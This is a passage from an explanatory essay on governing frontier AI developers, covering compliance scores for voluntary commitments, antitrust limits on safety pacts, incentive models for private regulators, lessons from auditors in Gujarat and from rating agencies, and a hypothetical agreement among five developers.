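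The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had had the least time to meet its commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Half the companies scored zero on the commitment to pay or reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

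The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary but 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because there were three questions on this commitment and none of the other five companies got full marks. All 16 together therefore scored at most 10 of a possible 48 points, or 21 per cent.

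A company can score low and still have kept its commitments, because most of them did not require it to publish anything and some security measures are kept secret for good reason. High scores can also mislead. Many companies did well on labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they made no models that produce them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

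We also can't tell from the scores how much penalties would have helped, because Wang and colleagues had no companies that faced penalties to compare. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, though neither group faced penalties. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' usual practices were already closer to what they promised, in which case some of them had little to change.

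The study is more useful as a warning about how to write an agreement. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about a quarter. They could settle these disagreements by discussion, but a company facing a $25 billion penalty would hire lawyers to argue about each one. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. "Give the model to an outside tester 30 days before release" would be much easier to enforce than "empower trust and safety teams", one of the actual commitments.

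A company can also withdraw a promise that it made only to itself. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the earlier version. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

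A few months later, Anthropic's research institute set out the company's case against pausing alone in an essay that Felstead discusses. It argued that if one developer stops, another takes the lead, and that everyone could be less safe if the least careful developers catch up. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and it could verify that they had. This is close to the enforcer strategy in Han's model, in which a developer acts safely with a partner that signs the agreement and races against one that refuses. Anthropic's position suggests that an agreement with inspectors and penalties might have held it to a pause when its own policy didn't, although a conditional promise is easy to make when nobody has met the conditions.

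### When enforcing the agreement may be illegal

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) creates a problem that the race models leave out. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But some kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead points out that an agreement between rivals to stop developing or releasing products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

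Courts may not accept safety as an excuse. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a disaster could be catastrophic and would mostly harm people who had no dealings with them. A developer's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

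Firm commitments, duties to notify the other companies, inspections and penalties make an agreement more effective, but they are also evidence that the companies agreed, which makes the agreement easier to attack in court. Required delays and joint expulsions seem riskier than forfeited deposits, because a delay keeps a product off the market and an expulsion could shut a rival out, while a forfeited deposit takes the offender's money but leaves its products on the market. The penalty that works best in the models is therefore one of the hardest to defend in an American court.

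Private lawsuits may already have begun. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, reports a lawsuit filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. ChatGPT wrote the post, so its analysis of the case deserves caution.

Companies also risk fines if their agreement stops them from exceeding a standard. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI companies could face charges if they agreed not to introduce safety measures. An agreement to test models for at least a month should therefore leave every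 signatory free to test for longer. The carmakers' case doesn't settle how the Commission would treat an agreement that raised safety but slowed releases.

### The argument over an exemption

American companies have had little official guidance on any of this. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026. The comment period closed in May, and a later aicentral newsletter reported that the agencies had not yet issued new guidelines. Holland & Knight, a law firm, says that existing protections, such as the law on cooperative research and production, would only partly cover such agreements.

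In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let developers discuss certain safety matters. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks they are asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection. Gomez has an interest too, since he competes with the companies that would benefit, but the concern is reasonable. If three large developers agree on an expensive safety test, a smaller competitor may not be able to afford it.

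Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to bring him specific concerns and alluded to a 2014 policy statement under which companies can share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company needed no waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google. But talking about threats carries much less legal risk than enforcing a delay, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

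The proposals in Congress had the same limitation. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. As described, the exemption would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a dangerous model, but not a group of developers that punished one of its members.

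Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough or such cooperation needed special protection.

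### Whether an independent enforcer helps

Competitors can reduce the legal risk by staying out of each other's decisions. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test and other developers pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself, there is little legal risk, but also no assurance that anyone will pause. If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is high. Felstead considers separate contracts between each developer and the same independent auditor easier to defend, but not safe, because one company's failed test still holds back another company's products.

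The voluntary agreements that Bova and colleagues have in mind could avoid that last difficulty. If a drone maker skips its month of testing, the regulator delays only that company. The others never agreed to stop work when another company fails to comply. An agreement about how to test would also look less like a limit on output than an agreement about how fast to develop would. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks AI companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. As Clubic reports, he believes they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. Felstead is less confident that judges would accept this.

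To get the most protection from an independent regulator, developers would have to let it decide on its own whether a company had broken the agreement and what penalty to apply. The regulator would also keep each company's release plans from the others. Fines would go to neither the regulator nor the competitors, so that none of them profited from a finding of guilt. Keeping the plans secret would make the agreement somewhat less reassuring to its members, who want to know what their rivals are doing. But the regulator could still announce that a company had broken a specific promise without revealing what the company was building.

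Even then, a court could find a conspiracy despite the separate contracts if each developer had signed only because the others did, as developers do in Han's model. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach certain thresholds, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. In a regulatory market, developers would have this defence when they met a government target, but not when they kept an additional promise to each other.

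## Who pays private regulators and who checks their work

Developers in a regulatory market choose and pay their own regulators, so a regulator may lose customers by reporting breaches and attract them through a reputation for leniency. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to recent American proposals, which would typically have developers select and pay the organisations that certify them.

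The problem already exists on a small scale. Kalkar and colleagues point out that some AI companies commission and pay the outside evaluators who assess them, which can create a conflict of interest.

The conflict is worse when there are few developers. Suppose six developers divide their business equally among three regulators. A regulator that loses one customer loses half its income, whereas one with 300 customers would lose very little. A developer could also influence its regulator without offering a bribe. The drone maker in the earlier examples would gain $30 million by skipping the month of testing it promised. If its regulator charges $2 million a year, the drone maker could offer it a ten-year contract worth $20 million, which would look like ordinary business.

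### What signatories want from an enforcer

A government target mostly benefits the public, so a developer has little reason to want it strictly enforced. But signatories to a voluntary safety agreement benefit when the others comply, so each wants a strict regulator for its rivals and a lenient one for itself.

If developers pick their own regulators, each is tempted to pick a lenient one and cheat. This recreates the prisoner's dilemma of Han's race, but with developers choosing regulators.

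A shared regulator would help by applying the same rules and inspectors to both developers. At a disaster probability of 0.6, each developer can average 51 per round under a strict regulator but only 31 under a lenient one, so they should agree on the strict one.

That argument assumes developers sign because they want their rivals to be careful. They might instead sign to reassure customers or discourage legislation. A weak enforcer would then serve them just as well, for less money and with less risk of embarrassment, so they might all prefer one. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these motives apart, since both kinds of signatory would announce the same agreement and praise the same regulator.

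### Why a regulator would pay for good inspections

Bova and colleagues ask why a private regulator would spend money on good inspections when poor ones are cheaper and the government can't tell the difference in advance. They leave bribery and competition for customers out of their model.

In the model, a high-quality regulator invests in staff and tools and catches an unsafe developer with probability p_h. A low-quality regulator skips that investment and catches an unsafe developer with probability p_l. Their profits before any government payment are r_h and r_l, and r_h is lower because good inspections cost more. In the main simulations, r_h = −1, r_l = 0, p_h = 0.6 and p_l = 0, so a high-quality regulator earns one unit less than a low-quality one before any payment, and a low-quality regulator never catches an unsafe developer.

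A flat payment to every regulator wouldn't change this. A payment of 5 would leave a high-quality regulator with 4 and a low-quality one with 5. The government has to make the payment depend on something it can observe.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay private regulators. Under a bounty incentive, the government pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe conduct. Under a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator but withdraws the payment from any that misses unsafe conduct. In the model, a regulator oversees two competing developers. If both are unsafe, it keeps the vigilant payment only if it catches both, which has a probability of p_h² or p_l².

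The regulator decides how much to invest before the developers decide how safe to be, and they can see its decision. With a government payment of 1.2 per developer, their payoff formulas give regulators these profits:

| Developers are | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
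| Safe only if the regulator is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

### Why bounties fail

Under the bounty, the low-quality regulator does better in every row. A bigger bounty would solve this problem when developers are never safe, because the high-quality regulator catches 60 per cent of them and so recovers its extra cost once the bounty exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

However, developers respond to good inspections by becoming safe. The regulator then has nothing to catch and earns no bounty, but it still has to pay for its staff and tools. It cuts back on both, and developers that notice start skipping safety work again.

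In the simulations, no regulator invests in good inspections in the long run, and developers behave as if there were no regulators. These regulators still hold their licences, and Bova and colleagues warn that they would give the public "a false impression of safety". In the 2024 journal version, Bova and colleagues call these payments "adversarial incentives" because they also set regulators against developers. They worry that this would make it harder for the two sides to agree on the risks, when many safety advocates work inside AI companies.

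A government could create a bounty without meaning to. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators may collect fines, and a regulator that kept them would earn more from breaches than from good conduct. Bova and colleagues give the example of a reputation system that rates regulators by how much unsafe conduct they report. If high ratings bring future work, regulators have much the same reason to lose interest once developers behave well.

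Software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, and these work well. But the company itself offers the reward because it wants to know about the flaws, and it usually faces no penalty beyond the cost of fixing them. Bova and colleagues expect that such a programme would run into the problems in their model if a regulator started punishing companies for the flaws it found.

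### When vigilant incentives work

The last row of the table matters most under a vigilant incentive. If developers are safe only under a high-quality regulator, successful deterrence now earns that regulator money, because it keeps its payment when there is no unsafe conduct to miss. A low-quality regulator loses its payment because it misses the unsafe developers it oversees.

Let g be the payment for each developer. The high-quality regulator earns r_h + g, and the low-quality one earns r_l + g × p_l², since it keeps the payment only if it happens to catch both developers. Investing is the better choice when

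r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l², or g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²).

With r_l = 0, r_h = −1 and p_l = 0, the right-hand side is (0 + 1)/(1 − 0), so the payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of good inspections. Bova and colleagues set it at 1.2 to speed up learning.

If cheap inspections sometimes work, the government has to pay more, because a low-quality regulator has some chance of keeping the money. If low-quality regulators catch half of unsafe developers (p_l = 0.5), the payment must exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33. A payment of 1.2 is too low once they catch more than about 41 per cent. By then the government also gets less for its money, because good inspections are only modestly better than cheap ones.

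The condition also explains why mixing the two incentives can fail. In the journal version, Bova and colleagues find that the market for good inspections collapses if bounties make up 20 per cent of the payment but survives if they make up 10 per cent. With a total payment of 1.2, the vigilant part is 0.96 in the first case and 1.08 in the second, so only the second is above the minimum of 1. The collapse therefore has more to do with the payment being close to the minimum than with small bounties being harmful. By the same formula, a total payment of 2 could include a 20 per cent bounty and still leave 1.6 for the vigilant part.

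### How regulators slip back

Vigilant incentives make unsafe conduct much less common in the simulated dilemma zone, but they don't eliminate it. The market tends to go through a cycle.

While all regulators are high-quality, a developer that is safe only because of them behaves the same as one that is always safe. The two do equally well, so over time developers can drift from conditional to unconditional safety. The government then has no missed breaches to punish, so it pays every regulator. In this case (the first row of the table), a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2. Regulators start to cut costs, and developers eventually discover that they can skip safety work again.

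If developers would respond to better inspections, a regulator that invests again gets its payment back, and the market recovers. If developers have become unsafe regardless of inspections, a regulator that invests expects to lose 0.57, so the market recovers slowly.

A much larger payment would persuade regulators to invest even then. According to the formulas, it would have to exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8, though Bova and colleagues report that a payment of 2 is enough in their simulations. But regulators would then also invest where developers face little risk and ignore inspections, and would punish those developers for taking worthwhile risks. Bova and colleagues therefore prefer a payment only a little above the minimum and accept some unsafe conduct, which they hope voluntary agreements might address.

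The results also depend on the number of developers. The main simulations have 50 developers and 50 regulators. With only 10 developers, behaviour becomes more erratic, and good regulators appear more often where the risk is low and less often in the dilemma zone. Bova and colleagues concede that inspections might then no longer be enough to protect society from large companies' systems. Reducing the number of regulators to 10 makes no difference, but regulators in this model don't compete for customers. Bova and colleagues expect that if they did, good regulators would be less common in markets with few regulators.

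They also expect developers to pay more to regulators that judge them favourably, which would widen the profit gap. If leniency brought in an extra 0.5 per developer, the gap would be 1.5 instead of 1, and a payment of 1.2 would be too small. Prestige could narrow the gap, because a developer that wants to impress its users might pay extra for a regulator they trust. The government might then have to pay less or nothing.

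### The government has to find what the regulator missed

All these results assume that the government discovers every unsafe developer that the regulator missed. Otherwise, it wouldn't know when to withdraw the payment. Bova and colleagues say that governments would need to know about the latest AI systems and be able to monitor developers independently, but their formula doesn't show how much the results depend on this ability.

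It is easy to add. Let d be the probability that the government discovers a miss. A low-quality regulator now loses its payment only if it misses something and the government finds out, so the condition becomes

g > (r_l − r_h)/(d × (1 − p_l²)).

With the earlier values, the payment must exceed 1/d, where d is the share of misses the government discovers. If the government discovers half of the misses, it must pay more than twice the extra cost of good inspections. If it discovers one in twenty, it must pay more than 20 times that cost. The payment of 1.2 in the simulations works only if the government discovers at least 83 per cent of the misses.

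Suppose there are six developers, and good inspections cost $3 million a year more per developer than poor ones. A government that finds every problem that inspectors miss needs to offer a total of just over $18 million a year, while one that finds only one in twenty needs to offer more than $360 million and pay it every year in which nothing seems to have gone wrong.

Relying on accidents to reveal what private regulators miss would be risky. Most unsafe conduct doesn't lead to an accident, and inspections are supposed to prevent the worst accidents. If 5 per cent of breaches cause a visible accident and the government learns about breaches in no other way, d can't be higher than 0.05.

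The government could also fine regulators for missing unsafe developers. Bova and colleagues add this penalty in the journal version and find that a large enough fine eliminates low-quality inspections at all but the lowest risks. In the formula above, a fine adds to what the regulator stands to lose. If the government finds one miss in five and pays 1.2, a fine of more than 3.8 is enough. But good regulators also miss things. In the model, a high-quality regulator facing two unsafe developers catches both only 36 per cent of the time. If it expects a heavy fine for an honest failure, it may decide not to enter the business. Bova and colleagues would not fine a regulator that could show it had done everything it could and hadn't exaggerated its confidence.

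A government that can find what private regulators miss may still have reason to use them, because checking their work can take much less effort than doing it. The government can check a random sample, and can do so after the event, when more evidence may be available. But it still needs staff who understand the systems, and a clever contract cannot make up for a lack of them.

### Compared with a government inspector

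Bova and colleagues also simulate a government that inspects developers itself, with the same detection rate of 0.6. It never cuts corners, so there is no cycle. They report that it removes the dilemma zone completely, which is better than the regulatory market does. (With the corrected payoffs, as shown earlier, a narrow strip of it remains.)

The government does worse where the risk is low. With a disaster probability of 0.1, a speed advantage of 1.5 and the prize counted in the same units as before, two unsafe developers would get about 0.68 each without inspections. Inspections that catch 60 per cent of unsafe developers slow them down and reduce this to 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 each would get if both were safe. Both stay unsafe anyway, because each would get even less by being safe alone.

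In this case, private regulators in the market would not invest. They can't deter the developers and would probably fail to catch both, so they would lose the government's payment. The developers would keep their 0.68. Bova and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of a regulatory market, because regulators stop inspecting when inspections aren't useful, and the government doesn't need to know the risk.

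However, regulators stop investing when they can't deter developers, which can happen because the risk is low or because the technology is too hard to inspect. Suppose the best available inspections catch 40 per cent of unsafe developers and the speed advantage is 1.5. Developers then become safe only above a risk of 0.6. At a risk of 0.5, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but inspections don't make them careful, so private regulators stop investing just when the government would want better inspections.

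The comparison also assumes the government cannot learn. A real agency could inspect less where it found little danger, though political pressure might prevent this. Bova and colleagues also find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern when harm to outsiders is large enough, which weakens the case for private regulators over a government inspector.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

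There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors, although it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator.

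Duflo and colleagues chose 233 of the experiment's 473 plants at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. They randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new system and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians checked a random sample of the measurements by repeating them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

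Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent were.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The better auditing also lowered the plants' emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a modest improvement compared with the normal variation between plants.

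This supports the objection to letting developers hire their own regulators. It also suggests that the auditors could have done accurate work under the old system but had little reason to. Bova and colleagues' model leaves out this problem, because its regulators choose only how much to invest, and a high-quality regulator always reports what it finds.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants in the new system got random assignment, the central fee and the repeat measurements together. It also did not test a vigilant incentive, though paying for accuracy is similar and may be better. A regulator that loses money only for missing breaches has a reason to report one whenever it is in doubt, but if it loses money for any wrong answer, it also has a reason to avoid false alarms.

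Measuring pollution is also much easier than inspecting an AI company. A technician can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Accuracy payments need a similarly reliable answer to check reports against. They would therefore suit a promise to give a model to an outside tester by a certain date better than a promise to test it properly.

### Rating agencies and aircraft inspectors

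Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage investments usually paid the agencies to rate those investments and could take their business to another agency. Many investments with top ratings later lost much of their value.

Hadfield and Clark see the rating agencies as a warning about private regulators. They blame a failure of oversight, noting that governments deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for wrong ratings and did not formally supervise them. Bova and colleagues use the same case as an example of complacency, because the agencies failed to notice new kinds of risk.

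The crisis made the bad ratings obvious to everyone, so d was eventually close to 1 for them. This didn't help, because there was no payment to withdraw and the raters faced little liability. The case doesn't show how much of the failure came from who paid the raters, from weak oversight, or from honest mistakes about an unfamiliar product. All three problems could arise with AI, where the products are also new and customers also want a favourable verdict quickly.

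Hadfield and Clark's other example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems. Unlike the rating agencies, Boeing had an official supervisor with legal powers, but Hadfield and Clark describe the FAA's oversight as grossly underfunded, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported the problem before the crashes. A regulatory market could fail in the same way if a government licensed private regulators but didn't fund anyone to check their work.

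### Replies on capture and competition

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Hadfield and Clark answer that government agencies already have this problem. Companies lobby, donate to election campaigns, supply the information that agencies rely on, and share a pool of staff with them. Private regulators add another layer that companies could corrupt, but Hadfield and Clark think that having several of them would also give the government several sources of data. Each regulator would have a reason to expose a competitor that was winning customers by being lenient.

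Bova and colleagues similarly expect that even a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of the regulators it might work with. But in a regulatory market, a developer usually needs only one regulator for each field and can choose it, so even if nine out of ten regulators are honest, it can hire the tenth. Having many regulators helps only if somebody notices which one the least careful developers are choosing.

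Bova and colleagues admit that capture could be worse than no regulation, because a false certificate may discourage politicians from acting when they need to. They also accept that a developer can outbid any payment the government offers when the prize for being first is large enough. Neither version of the model includes collusion.

Hadfield and Clark say competition among regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies are developing a particular kind of AI, because every regulator needs several customers and must be at risk of losing some of them. Competition can also fail if one regulator dominates, if switching regulators is expensive, or if regulators collude. They propose competition law, limits on market share and rules that make switching cheaper. They also hope that regulators will work in many countries, which would give them more customers.

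These remedies would be more useful for AI in hiring or banking, where there are many companies to regulate, than for the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies build. A limit on market share would still leave each regulator with one or two very large customers, and lowering the cost of switching regulators would make it easier for those customers to leave.

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators cannot replace political will. The government still has to hire technical experts and pay for oversight, even if fees from developers cover part of the cost. They also mention the opposite danger, that legislators might take over writing the detailed rules after a serious accident. Developers who expected this might stop cooperating with private regulators before it happened.

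### Breaking the link between payer and inspector

The Gujarat experiment suggests some remedies, but not all of them fit a regulatory market. Random assignment prevents a developer from rewarding a lenient regulator with more business. But it also prevents developers from choosing their regulator, and Hadfield and Clark rely on that choice to produce cheaper and better methods. A regulator has less reason to improve if it gets the same number of customers whatever it does.

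A government could keep some competition by giving more assignments to regulators that did well in repeat audits. Regulators would then compete to be accurate, and developers would have no say in the result. Regulators could also compete on cost if the fee were fixed, because a regulator that found a cheaper method would keep the savings. But it might also save money by doing less work, so the government would still need repeat audits.

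Random assignment would be awkward where qualified regulators are scarce. A newly assigned team might need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and a draw between only two or three regulators would be fairly easy to predict. Assigning a regulator for three years at a time would reduce the time spent learning new systems, but it would also give the company and its inspectors more time to become friendly. Random assignment would also make international business harder. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a developer can choose one regulator that several countries accept, but separate national lotteries might give it a different regulator in each country.

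With pooled fees, developers pay into a common fund, which then pays the regulators. Kalkar and colleagues, who want evaluators to be financially independent without burdening taxpayers, also discuss using a fund to separate who pays from who evaluates. But pooling alone does little if developers can still choose their regulators, because they can reward lenient ones with their business even though the money comes from the fund.

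Signatories to a voluntary agreement could pay several years' fees in advance and lose the money if they left. An independent body would have to run the fund, because signatories that controlled the budget could weaken the regulator by underfunding it. This wouldn't require public money, but there would also be no government payment to withdraw from a regulator that missed a breach. The fund could imitate a vigilant incentive by holding back part of each regulator's fee for a few years and keeping it if a missed breach came to light. In Bova and colleagues' proposal, a government makes the payments, but they don't specify how it would divide the cost among taxpayers, developers and users.

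The other remedies depend on repeat audits, which give the government or the fund a way to find breaches that regulators missed. Not every audit has to be repeated. Suppose a regulator would gain $10 million by overlooking a breach, the overseer repeats one audit in five, and a repeat audit finds the breach 80 per cent of the time. The chance of exposure is then 16 per cent, so exposure would have to cost the regulator at least $62.5 million to deter it, which is more than many small firms could pay.

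The most a government can take from such a firm may be its licence. If the licence earns $5 million a year in profit and the regulator values it at ten years' profit, losing it costs $50 million, which is too little to deter corruption in this example. Higher profits would make the licence more valuable and the regulator more careful. But competition between regulators, which is supposed to make regulation cheaper, also lowers their profits and so makes them easier to corrupt. If the overseer repeated more audits, say two in five, the loss needed to deter corruption would fall to about $31 million, and the threat to withdraw the licence would be enough.

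The regulator must also believe that the government would carry out the threat. Hadfield and Clark say this requires that there are enough other regulators and that developers can switch to them easily. With only three regulators, withdrawing one licence could leave a third of the industry without legally required oversight, and the other two might not have the staff to take over. A government could first suspend the licence for new customers or attach conditions to it, which would cost the regulator money without leaving its existing customers unsupervised.

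## How voluntary agreements and government targets could work together

A private regulator that enforces both a government target and a voluntary agreement between developers would apply two sets of rules to the same company. Nobody has tried this with AI, so an invented case is the easiest way to see how it might work.

### A hypothetical with five developers

Suppose five companies, Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Oak, build a country's most capable AI models. The government sets one target for all of them: no model on the market may give an attacker real help in killing more than 50 people. Each company must hire a licensed regulator, which turns the target into a set of secret tests and a maximum permitted score.

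Ash, Birch and Cedar also promise each other that they will give every new model to outside testers for 60 days before release. They hire the same regulator to check that they meet the target and keep the promise. Elm and Oak don't sign. Elm thinks its models are too weak to need 60 days of testing, and Oak is behind and hopes to catch up by releasing sooner.

The three signatories reserve the right to shorten their own testing if Elm or Oak is about to release a rival model. In Han's race, this kind of threat makes signing attractive. Here, though, the signatories can drop only the 60 days, and their models must still pass the regulator's secret tests. The government target therefore limits how careless they can be when they retaliate. This is safer for the public, but it also gives Elm and Oak less reason to sign.

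The signatories choose delay as the penalty. Their regulator expects to catch four out of five developers that cut testing short, so the delay must be at least 1.25 days for each day saved. They set it at 1.5 days to be safe, and the regulator counts the delay from the date the offender's next model would otherwise be ready.

Before each release, the regulator visits the signatory once for both purposes. It runs the secret tests on the model and confirms that the testers had 60 days with the same version the company is about to sell. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an assessment should apply only to the version the assessor examined. The contract therefore has to specify whether the 60 days start again if Birch gives its model a new tool on day 50.

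Birch is the first to break the agreement. It releases a model after 40 days of testing, but the model scores well below the maximum, so Birch has broken no law. The regulator delays Birch's next release by 30 days and tells Ash and Cedar that Birch cut its testing short, without revealing anything about the model. Elm releases a model with no outside testing and faces no penalty. Birch's managers may complain that they tested for 40 days longer than Elm, yet only Birch was penalized. But if Birch faced no penalty either, Ash and Cedar would have little reason to trust its next promise.

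Cedar then breaks both the agreement and the law. It releases a model after 20 days, and ten days later the outside testers find that the model can help an attacker disable a city's water treatment. The regulator runs more tests and finds that the model's score is above the maximum. The government orders Cedar to withdraw the model until it fixes the problem, which takes 90 days. Under the agreement, Cedar must also accept a 60-day delay because it released the model 40 days early.

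If the two penalties overlap, Cedar loses 90 days, the same as if it had never signed, so the agreement adds no further penalty for the most dangerous kind of breach. The contract has to make the penalties run one after the other, for a total of 150 days, or use a separate penalty such as a lost deposit.

The regulator might prefer not to look closely at why Cedar stopped testing on day 20. It passed Cedar's model before release, so the evidence against Cedar also shows that the regulator's own tests missed something. Under a vigilant incentive, the regulator could lose its government payment for this. Signatories that use one regulator for both jobs would therefore still need someone else to repeat some of its audits.

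After the two breaches, Ash decides the agreement is losing it customers for little benefit, and gives notice. Under the contract, it must keep the promise for six more months, and for any model the testers already have. Without a notice period, a developer could leave the agreement the day before a release.

Birch and Cedar must then decide whether to keep to the agreement while three rivals move faster, or end it. Either way, the government's limit still applies to all five developers. If the agreement had been the only protection, its collapse would have led to a race without limits.

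### What the contracts have to settle

Before signing, developers would want to know whether the government will see the evidence the regulator gathers under the agreement. Suppose Ash thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one of its models will exceed the limit by accident, which would bring a $1 billion fine if the government found out. If access to the outside testers' findings would raise the government's chance of finding out from 30 to 60 per cent, signing adds 0.1 × 0.3 × $1 billion, or $30 million, to Ash's expected costs. If the agreement is otherwise worth only $20 million to Ash, Ash will not sign, and the government will get neither the evidence nor the extra testing.

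But a regulator that kept everything private might know that a dangerous model was on sale and do nothing about it. A compromise would keep breaches like Birch's private among the signatories but require the regulator to report anything that suggested a breach of the government's target. This would still put some companies in Ash's position off signing. Fewer would be put off if the law already gave regulators full access to every developer, because a company could then hide little by refusing to sign.

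Signatories would also have to decide whether to share a regulator. Sharing makes it easier for them to trust each other's inspections, but one failure can then damage both the voluntary agreement and the system for meeting the government target. If the regulator lost its licence, Ash, Birch and Cedar would lose their legally required oversight and their enforcer at the same time. They could instead keep separate regulators for the target and jointly hire one group of outside testers. They would then need to agree who decides whether a company has broken the promise, since a company's own regulator might be lenient.

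To encourage developers to sign the agreement, a government could let them use the same test results for the agreement and the target while keeping both standards. This would be safer than letting the agreement replace the target, for example by exempting signatories from the secret tests, although an exemption would probably lead more developers to sign. The agreement requires a procedure and does not limit the result. If Cedar had completed all 60 days of testing, learned that its model was dangerous and released it anyway, it would still have kept its promise.

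### When a second layer helps

Bova and colleagues hope that voluntary agreements will cover more of the dilemma zone if a government pays private regulators modestly to avoid over-regulation. The payoffs used earlier to study detection allow a rough check of this idea.

Suppose inspections under the government target catch 40 per cent of unsafe developers. As the earlier table shows, developers then remain unsafe in part of the dilemma zone, at risks from 0.33 to 0.60. If the regulator is no better at catching broken promises and imposes the same penalty, developers will keep a promise only at risks above 0.59, so the agreement would add almost nothing.

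A voluntary agreement would add much more if developers promised something easier to check, such as giving a model to a named tester. With a detection rate of 0.75, two developers that expect each other to be honest would keep the promise at any risk above 0.33, which covers the whole dilemma zone.

The government could make the same testing compulsory and check it equally well. With the same payoffs, developers would then test at any risk above about 0.07, even between 0.07 and 0.33, where they would have gained more from speed. A voluntary agreement lets them decline the testing. Combining government targets with voluntary agreements is therefore most useful for safety work that is easy to check but worthwhile only for riskier models.

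The agreement might also help keep good inspectors in business when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.60, where regulators that can't deter developers would otherwise stop investing. Fees from signatories would give regulators another reason to keep skilled staff.

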